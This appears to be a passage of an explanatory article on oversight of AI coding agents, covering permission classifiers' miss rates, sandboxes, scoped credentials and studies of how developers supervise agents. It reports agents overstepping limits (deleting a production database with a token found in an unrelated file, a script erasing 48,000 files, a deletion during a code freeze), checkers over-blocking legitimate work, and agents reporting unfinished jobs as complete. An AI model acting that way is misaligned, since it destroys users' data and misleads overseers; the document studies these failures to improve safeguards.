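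Auto mode has much more trouble with requests whose limits are unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up old files. Each request made its purpose clear but deliberately left open exactly what the agent could change or how risky the change was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The classifier still missed 70.3% of those that reached it, and it blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it checked. Ji and colleagues note that their workload differs from Anthropic's and that their results do not contradict the 17% figure.

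In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and the checker in Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, approved 80%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized actions. These samples gave no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones.

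The results for Claude Code show how much a miss rate depends on the test:

| What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real overreaching actions at Anthropic | 17% |
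| 24 out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The high rates in the last two rows may reflect missing information rather than bad reasoning by the classifier. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets and didn't say whose files, but the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls, so the checkers had to guess it.

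Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. Codex's misses fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the clearer requests, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences were complete because they came from the answer key, whereas a real user would probably forget something. Still, a developer who writes "only my own files, only in the test environment" is likely to prevent more trouble than one who waits for an approval prompt.

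The 67% starting point differs from the earlier 54% because the checker doesn't always give the same answer. In three rounds of judging the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before when given a stronger checker from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but the stronger model had refused to give any verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

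These ambiguous cases are the best argument for asking a person. The developer who wrote "delete the old experiment files" knows whose files they meant, but the classifier may not have that information. Neither study tested developers on the same actions, so nobody knows how many would have read the command closely enough to use what they knew.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live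 database.

This doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

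The company's productivity figure has a similar weakness. The company reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could explain the difference, but the people who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of coding agents, or may have had more work that divides into small, safe changes. A count of pull requests also leaves out how large or useful they were. A fair test would assign developers to the two modes at random.

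### When to check by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. According to its earlier report, auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had been bypassing all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

Developers can combine both methods in one session. An ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so a team can reserve prompts for the few commands that need a person's approval. The online shop with the faulty price column could add an ask rule for the command that runs database migrations. The developer would then get one prompt before the migration, without having approved forty test runs just before it. They would still have to check the migration script and the database settings before answering.

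## Limiting what an agent can reach

An approval prompt before the shop's migration only helps if the developer notices what is wrong with the migration, whereas a limit on access works even when nobody is watching. If the agent's login can't change the live database, a bad migration fails there, regardless of how vague the request was or how a classifier rated the migration. Such a limit also stops some legitimate work, because it blocks harmful and useful actions alike.

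### File and network sandboxes

With a file sandbox, the operating system lets the agent write only to certain folders. Docker, whose container software is commonly used to build sandboxes, describes a routine cleanup that Claude did without one. Claude ran a command that deleted three project folders and, because of a stray `~/` at the end, the user's entire home directory. The user lost years of project files, family photos and the computer's saved passwords. In a sandbox limited to the project, the same command could have deleted the three folders but not the photos.

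A network sandbox restricts which outside hosts the agent can contact. It can stop the agent from sending private code to an unknown site or a delete request to a hosting company. A team usually needs both a network sandbox and a filesystem sandbox, because an agent confined to one folder can still wipe a remote database if it has the password and an open connection.

Neither kind of limit protects what the agent is allowed to reach. An agent allowed to edit the project folder can ruin unfinished work in it, and one allowed to contact a hosting company can send it a harmful request.

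A sandbox can also stop an agent from installing a package, using a tool outside the project or testing a fix against a real service until somebody widens the limits. Some users remove the limits altogether. One user reports in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, so the user gave it full access. About 240 GB then disappeared from the user's drive during a job that involved downloading a repository. A more convenient sandbox might have prevented this loss, since the user would have had less reason to turn it off.

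### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported losing most of a project on a Windows computer to a cleanup script that Claude Code had written. The project analyzed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer gave the agent eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten jobs went well.

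The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"), reconstructs what happened:

1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.
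2. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files.
3. The script went through the junctions as if they were folders and deleted what it found on the other side.
4. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were the working project.

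The script also damaged the folder where Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

Programmers have made this kind of mistake for a long time. Microsoft (2025) describes how a Windows program that empties its own temporary folder can delete system files if someone has replaced that folder with a junction.

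A permission prompt would probably not have saved the project. The developer would have seen a request to run a script that deleted the old mirror, which was part of the job. To spot the danger, the developer would have had to read the script, remember the 614 junctions and know how the script's delete function handled them. A classifier would have had much the same difficulty.

A sandbox that allowed writing only inside the mirror would have protected the working files, provided it checked each file's actual location. One that allowed writing to the whole project might not have, if the working files were in the same permitted folder. The developer also had no easy way to turn on a sandbox, because Claude Code's built-in one works on Windows only if the user installs WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

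The developer could have restored the files from a current copy on another machine, but admitted not having one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026) describes the file history as unrecoverable. The account comes entirely from the developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) notes is no longer online. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss.

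### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a program gives a service to prove it has permission to do something. A narrow credential works only for particular projects, environments or operations, and a short-lived one soon expires. Both limit the damage when an agent uses a credential wrongly or finds one it wasn't meant to have.

Narrow, short-lived credentials take more work to manage. Somebody has to work out what each job needs, create a separate credential for it and replace that credential when it expires. If the credential is too narrow or expires too soon, the agent stops partway through the job. One broad token that never expires avoids this work, which is why developers often leave such tokens on their machines.

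A token like this made the PocketOS accident possible. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

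The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

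The agent then sent Railway one request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, erasing the live database and the backups stored with it. This took about nine seconds.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. But such a mix-up is easy to believe, because the request identified the volume only by a code and didn't mention staging or production.

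The agent also had a written rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion wasn't a Git command, though the agent's reply described it as a breach of the rule. Since a model can fail to follow written rules, Crane concludes that the hosting service and its tokens have to enforce the real limits.

Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. An approval prompt would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion here than in the September accident, because the word `volumeDelete` was visible and the task didn't require deleting anything. A network sandbox would have blocked the request unless Railway's address was on its allowlist, but a team working on a staging system hosted by Railway might well have added it.

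### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token that the agent found by itself, and both published the request, which went to Railway's address. Some retellings get this wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the accident partly to a decision to give the agent access to production.

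Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full permissions. But Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be restricted to a single environment. The token at PocketOS covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

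Each of them seems partly right. A token restricted to staging could not have given the agent access to the live database. But the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of the account they cover, and the post doesn't describe any that could change web addresses but not delete storage. If Crane needed the token for the live site's addresses, even the narrowest kind might have let the agent delete the live database. In either case, an expiry date would have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it.

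Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work and Railway for carrying out the deletion request immediately. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, told Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026) that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old part of Railway's interface. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

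The agent's decision to delete something without being asked is hard to excuse, but it was able to do so much damage only because of choices people had made earlier. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Railway waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when someone requested it through its website, but deleted it immediately when a program sent the same request. Railway has since applied the same delay to requests from programs, according to Tom's Hardware, which described Railway's post as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

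Another customer had already run into the same gap. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer describes using `volumeDelete` on 13 April to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the live data. The customer doesn't mention an agent.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service where the user signs in with a browser, chooses which projects to share and gets a short-lived token that is never saved to disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there because it has only a fixed set of tools, but this goes too far, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, opened by sungkhum, another user was still asking for keys with a narrower scope some time after the accident.

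### Separate test and production environments

Production is the live system that customers use. Most teams also keep a test or staging environment, where they can break things without affecting anyone. An agent that can reach only the test environment can't destroy live data, even if its commands are wrong.

PocketOS had a staging environment, but one token gave access to both staging and production. Separating environments works only if their credentials are separate too, including the database addresses and passwords in a project's settings files. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) mentions a case where a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables because the settings file pointed at production.

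A second environment costs money, and somebody has to keep its structure the same as the live one's. It may also fail to reproduce a bug that depends on real data. Copying customer records into it makes the tests more realistic but exposes those records to the agent and everyone else with access.

Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website in July 2026. The agent's task was to rework some pages that compared software tools. It could read the repository, run commands and repair the database's structure and content, with no manual confirmation.

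The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure from a project's code. Older versions of Prisma can work out what that structure should be by replaying all the project's migrations in a "shadow" database, which they wipe at the start of every run. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma erased the live data and began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations.

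The accident affected all 22 tables and removed the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished completely because the old migrations had never included them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild and refill the site.

This command would have been very hard to judge from an approval prompt. "Diff" normally means a comparison, and nothing in the command mentioned deletion. The developer would have had to notice which address followed the word "shadow" and know that Prisma wipes the database at that address. A network sandbox would have allowed the connection, because the agent needed that database for its work. A read-only login to the live database would have prevented the loss, as would giving the agent access only to a separate test database.

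Madden, writing for Prisma, argues that the tool was the real problem. Warnings do little to stop an agent that is trying to make a command succeed, especially when the error message names the option that turns the warning off. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command for wiping a database. Madden is promoting a new product, but this change does prevent the mistake that emptied the developer's site. Madden acknowledges that it can't protect a database from an agent that has the password and connects without using Prisma. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations itself, so neither the developer nor the agent would need that password.

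The risk had already drawn attention in July 2025, when an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent evidently still had permission to change the database, so the freeze was an instruction and not a technical limit. If the user had been able to remove that permission until the freeze ended, the deletion would have failed.

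### Protected branches

Branch protection similarly limits what an agent can do to shared code. If a team requires a colleague's approval for changes to the main branch and forbids force-pushes, an agent can still damage its own branch but can't change the main branch without that approval.

Requiring review delays small fixes, and it delays urgent repairs unless somebody has permission to skip the rule. A developer working alone has no colleague to review changes and may only be able to use the ban on force-pushes.

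Branch protection applies to the shared repository, so it doesn't protect work the developer hasn't committed and pushed. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* lists three reports between 25 April and 8 May 2026 of Claude Code destroying uncommitted work with Git commands. Committing often and pushing to a separate branch would protect most of that work. It would also have given the developer who lost 48,000 files a recent copy.

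### Backups the agent cannot delete

A backup limits how much work an accident can permanently destroy. It has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or an agent that can delete the data can delete the backup too. A delay before deletions take effect gives similar protection for a few days.

PocketOS had backups on the same volume as its database and another copy that was three months old. When Crane wrote the account, the company had restored the older copy and was reconstructing recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers were already arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

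Accounts differ on how much data was lost in the end. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident tracker, lists "significant data loss". The Deep Dive reports that three months of data were still missing after the recovery. But according to Leib, Crane announced on the Sunday that the data was back and credited Railway's chief executive with restoring it within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer recovered everything from disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site. The customer and the supplier agree on this despite their public quarrel, so the three-month gap probably comes from Crane's first post, written before the recovery.

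PocketOS had no good reason to expect this rescue. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer who had made the same request on 13 April that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A company should plan around the backups it knows it can restore. It also needs to practice restoring them, which takes time, and restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work. Even a perfect backup can't give customers back the hours the system was down or retrieve data an agent has sent to a stranger.

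### Accident reports have no denominator

These accidents show that certain sequences of events can happen, and often which missing limit would have prevented them. That is enough reason to move a production token out of an agent's reach. They don't show how likely an accident is, because nobody has published a count of all the sessions where one could have happened. Yurukusa's three reports would mean one loss per 10,000 sessions if they came from 30,000 sessions, or one per 10 million if they came from 30 million. The number of accidents is also unknown, because many people who lose work never report it.

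Publicized accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, helped by a striking apology from the agent. A bad migration that slowly corrupts a few records is much less newsworthy, and its victims may never trace the damage to an agent. Successful limits are even less visible, because a developer whose sandbox blocks a deletion has little reason to post about it.

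Retelling can make one event look like several. The AI Incident Database's entry on the July database accident, *Incident 1676*, lists three reports, which are the developer's Reddit post and two websites' accounts of the same event. The entry dates the accident to 28 July, while one of the websites dates it to early August. A first report can also be wrong about which program was at fault. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding uncommitted work, but later traced the fault to a tool of their own.

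We also can't use these reports to rank products. Claude models appear in most of the accidents described here, which could reflect how the models behave, how many programmers use them or which stories journalists choose. We can't tell from the reports whether agents are more careless than people, because accidents caused by people rarely make the news.

A benchmark counts every run, so it can measure how often agents fail. But its tasks normally run in disposable environments, with no customers and no forgotten tokens that give access to production systems. An agent that wipes a practice database, rebuilds it and then passes the tests can score as well as one that never touched it.

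## How developers supervise agents in practice

Restricting an agent's access doesn't keep it on the right task. An agent that can't access the live database can still spend an hour fixing the wrong bug, and the developer will catch this early only by checking what it is doing. Usage logs show how long agents run and how often people stop them, but researchers need interviews, observation and surveys to find out whether anyone is watching while the agents work.

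### Longer runs and more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, meaning the time Claude worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

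Anthropic also found that experienced users were more likely than newer ones to let Claude act without any manual approval, but interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

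Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and suggests asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

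Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. These questions help only when the model recognizes that it is unsure. By its own account, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed instead of asking. Auto mode now encourages Claude to continue without asking, so the balance between questions and interruptions may have changed since the study.

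### What an interruption can show

An interruption shows that a developer was paying attention, but not that they stepped in at the right time. Stopping an agent just before it deletes a database column and stopping it just after both count as one interruption. Interruption counts also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

People often interrupted Claude for reasons other than a mistake. In 32% of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue by themselves. Claude assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying sessions to check them. The turn lengths don't depend on Claude's classifications, since they come from timing.

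Part of the rise in interruptions could come from a change in how people refuse actions. Users who approve actions by hand can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, which they can't do under full auto-approval. At the 3% rejection rate in Anthropic's later figures, a new user who answers three prompts in a turn has about a 9% chance of rejecting at least one (1 − 0.97³), on top of the 5% chance of an interruption. Unless Anthropic already counted rejections as interruptions, that new user may stop the agent more often than an experienced one.

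The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default at the time made new users more likely to approve each action. Auto mode is now the default, so most new users start out approving few actions manually, before they have learned when an agent is likely to go wrong.

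The length of a turn is an even weaker sign of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzed Claude Code activity at customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The median session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. In a small sample of long runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both look highly autonomous because they ran for a long time, but they made few decisions.

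Jellyfish also classed 83% of the longest turns as having low human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. This is partly a result of the measurement, because a turn ends when the user types something and so can become very long only if the user doesn't type. The measure doesn't distinguish a user who reads every line of output without typing from one who has stepped away.

### Watching, waiting and planning

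Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers what they do before, during and after an agent's work. They found four forms of oversight:

- A priori control: setting permissions and writing standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- Co-planning: working out an approach with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces.
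- Real-time monitoring: following the agent's actions or reasoning and stopping it if necessary.
- Post hoc review: checking the result and correcting it.

The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never deliberately followed its reasoning, and the others mostly glanced at it. Intervening could also be frustrating. One developer said that correcting the agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

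This finding is evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users watch actively, but the two groups were probably doing different work. The developers interviewed in July and August 2025 gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to monitor. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. People who leave agents running for an hour may watch them more, or may have even less patience for it.

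Recent observations suggest that developers both monitor agents and do other things while waiting for them. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised their agents, and they distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned the next job or supervised another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Another read the output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if things looked badly wrong.

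Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit discussions about supervising agents. In the first 30, they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring. These counts fit the interviews, where most of the effort came before and after the agent's run. But they don't measure time, since people may write more about whatever they find difficult.

Developers in these discussions put a lot of effort into planning so they would have less to watch and correct later. One wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could edit, the expected behavior and what the agent must not touch. Others had the agent question them until there were no gaps left for it to fill, or had one model write a plan and another criticize it. For the shop's price bug, such a plan could rule out the migration that deletes the column, as long as the agent followed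 it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often judged finished work by the quality of the agent's plan, without checking closely whether the agent had followed it. They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but developers who trust the agent with unfamiliar technology are checking least carefully where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

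Careful planning may also be less common than these accounts suggest. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start. They refined their requests and actively managed the agent throughout. Participants in both interview studies were experienced users who had agreed to discuss their methods, so they may plan more than most developers.

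In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That answer could cover constant attention or an occasional glance. Their reasons for intervening are more informative:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
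| It changed more than they had requested | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Supervision during a run therefore seems to serve mainly to keep the agent on task. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, and they are also harder to stop by watching. The deletions of the 48,000 files and of PocketOS's database each took less than two minutes.

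Supervising an agent is also demanding. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding code they hadn't written. 41% often found that an agent had reported a job complete when parts were missing or broken, so they couldn't safely rely on its final message instead of checking the work.

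### Who makes the decisions

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build) and 20% of the execution decisions (the details). The study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude.

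These percentages count all decisions equally, regardless of their importance. In the price bug, choosing to delete the column would probably count as an execution decision, since it concerns how to write the migration. A developer could therefore make every planning decision in that session while Claude made the decision that erased the prices.

Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, as distinct from their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must apply can be an expert at that task. The ratings depended on how precise users' directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. On average, Claude took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. Knowing the subject well seems to let people hand over more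 work at a time.

Experts' sessions also went better. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards, so it inferred success from the transcripts. It used one classifier to assess, from the whole session, whether the user had achieved their goal. It used another to check for solid evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matched the work, or the user's confirmation that the result was right. A session counted as a verified success only if it met the first test and had at least one piece of solid evidence.

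By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. Anthropic adjusted these rates to compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and users with similar occupations. Some successful sessions leave no commit or test result, so the low rates don't mean that most sessions failed. With partial successes included, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others.

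The gap between novices and experts was wider in sessions that ran into trouble. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of them with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This suggests that people who know the subject are better at getting an agent out of trouble, which matters more for supervision than how much the agent does when all goes well.

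Some of the difference in success between novices and experts could come from how expertise and success are measured, though. Asking Claude to run tests can make a user look more expert, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. The classifier may also rate a user as more competent because the session went smoothly.

Even a verified success can be a bad result, because a session that produced the shop's price-deleting migration could pass the tests and qualify.

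### Where developers refuse autonomy

Developers consider more than an agent's capabilities when deciding how much to delegate. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models placed the 1,535 answers on a five-level scale, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models.

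In 74% of the answers, developers would accept at most AI work that needed their approval before it took effect. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they stopped it, and in 16% they would accept full automation. Developers were most open to delegating testing, security scans and similar checks. They typically wanted only suggestions for design and planning, and much the same for the group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. Some wanted no AI in mentoring because they saw it as a relationship between people.

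Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they welcomed its suggestions. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers who enjoyed a task or saw it as part of who they are were less willing to let AI make decisions without their approval. Those facing heavy demands were more willing, so the developers most willing to give up that approval may also have the least energy to check the result.

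These effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability was associated with about 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work. The answers also come from one company that strongly encourages AI use, and they describe preferences. People may delegate more than they say they want to when a deadline is close.

Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers already gave their agents. For testing, 53% of developers gave them high autonomy, compared with 34% for planning. But the kind of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while consistent differences between developers explained about 28%. Choudhuri and colleagues likewise found large differences between people doing the same kind of work. If a team lets each member decide how much autonomy to give, one may therefore check every step of a task that another would leave to the agent.

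### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

In a February study, Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. If people kept giving the same model longer jobs, it may have been capable of them from the start. But changes in the product, the users or the kind of work could also explain the steady rise, and turns that spend an hour waiting for tests would make the longest turns longer even if users didn't trust the agent any more than before.

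Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people can step in less without results getting worse. It is weaker evidence of unused capability, because the models and the product improved over the same months and employees may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

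The study compares its longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that these numbers measure different things. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, so a short turn can use the model's full capability.

Claude later ran for much longer without interruption under auto mode, which was stronger evidence that the old permission prompts had been stopping agents that could have continued. But an agent can run for a long time without doing useful work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also describes an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 command-line sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. Some of the rest was probably temporary or experimental, but more autonomy could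 also mean more discarded code.

The right amount of autonomy also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents run freely on prototypes, while one who worked on part of a larger system approved every line. Both approaches could be sensible, even with the same model. An agent that succeeds half the time may be worth running unsupervised on a throwaway demo, but not on a database migration.

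When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned more reliable work, and 59% mentioned clear limits on what the agent may do, a better view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. A more capable model wouldn't provide these last three by itself. Developers could already keep better track of their agents' actions, since only 20% reported logging or auditing them.

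## Reviewing the finished change

When an agent has worked unattended, the pull request is usually the first thing a person examines, and few developers keep logs that show how the agent produced it. Reviewing the finished change is then the main human check, and also the last one on teams that automatically deploy every merged change.

Passing tests can't replace review. Tests check only behavior that someone thought to write down, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same misunderstanding into both. A reviewer can check whether the change is what the user wanted, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it does something the tests don't cover. In the shop's price bug, the tests pass with either migration, but a reviewer who reads the script can see that it deletes the column.

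Review also means that a second person understands some of the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why a change removed a particular component. For code written by agents, the share was 17%.

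### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit use of its AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound.

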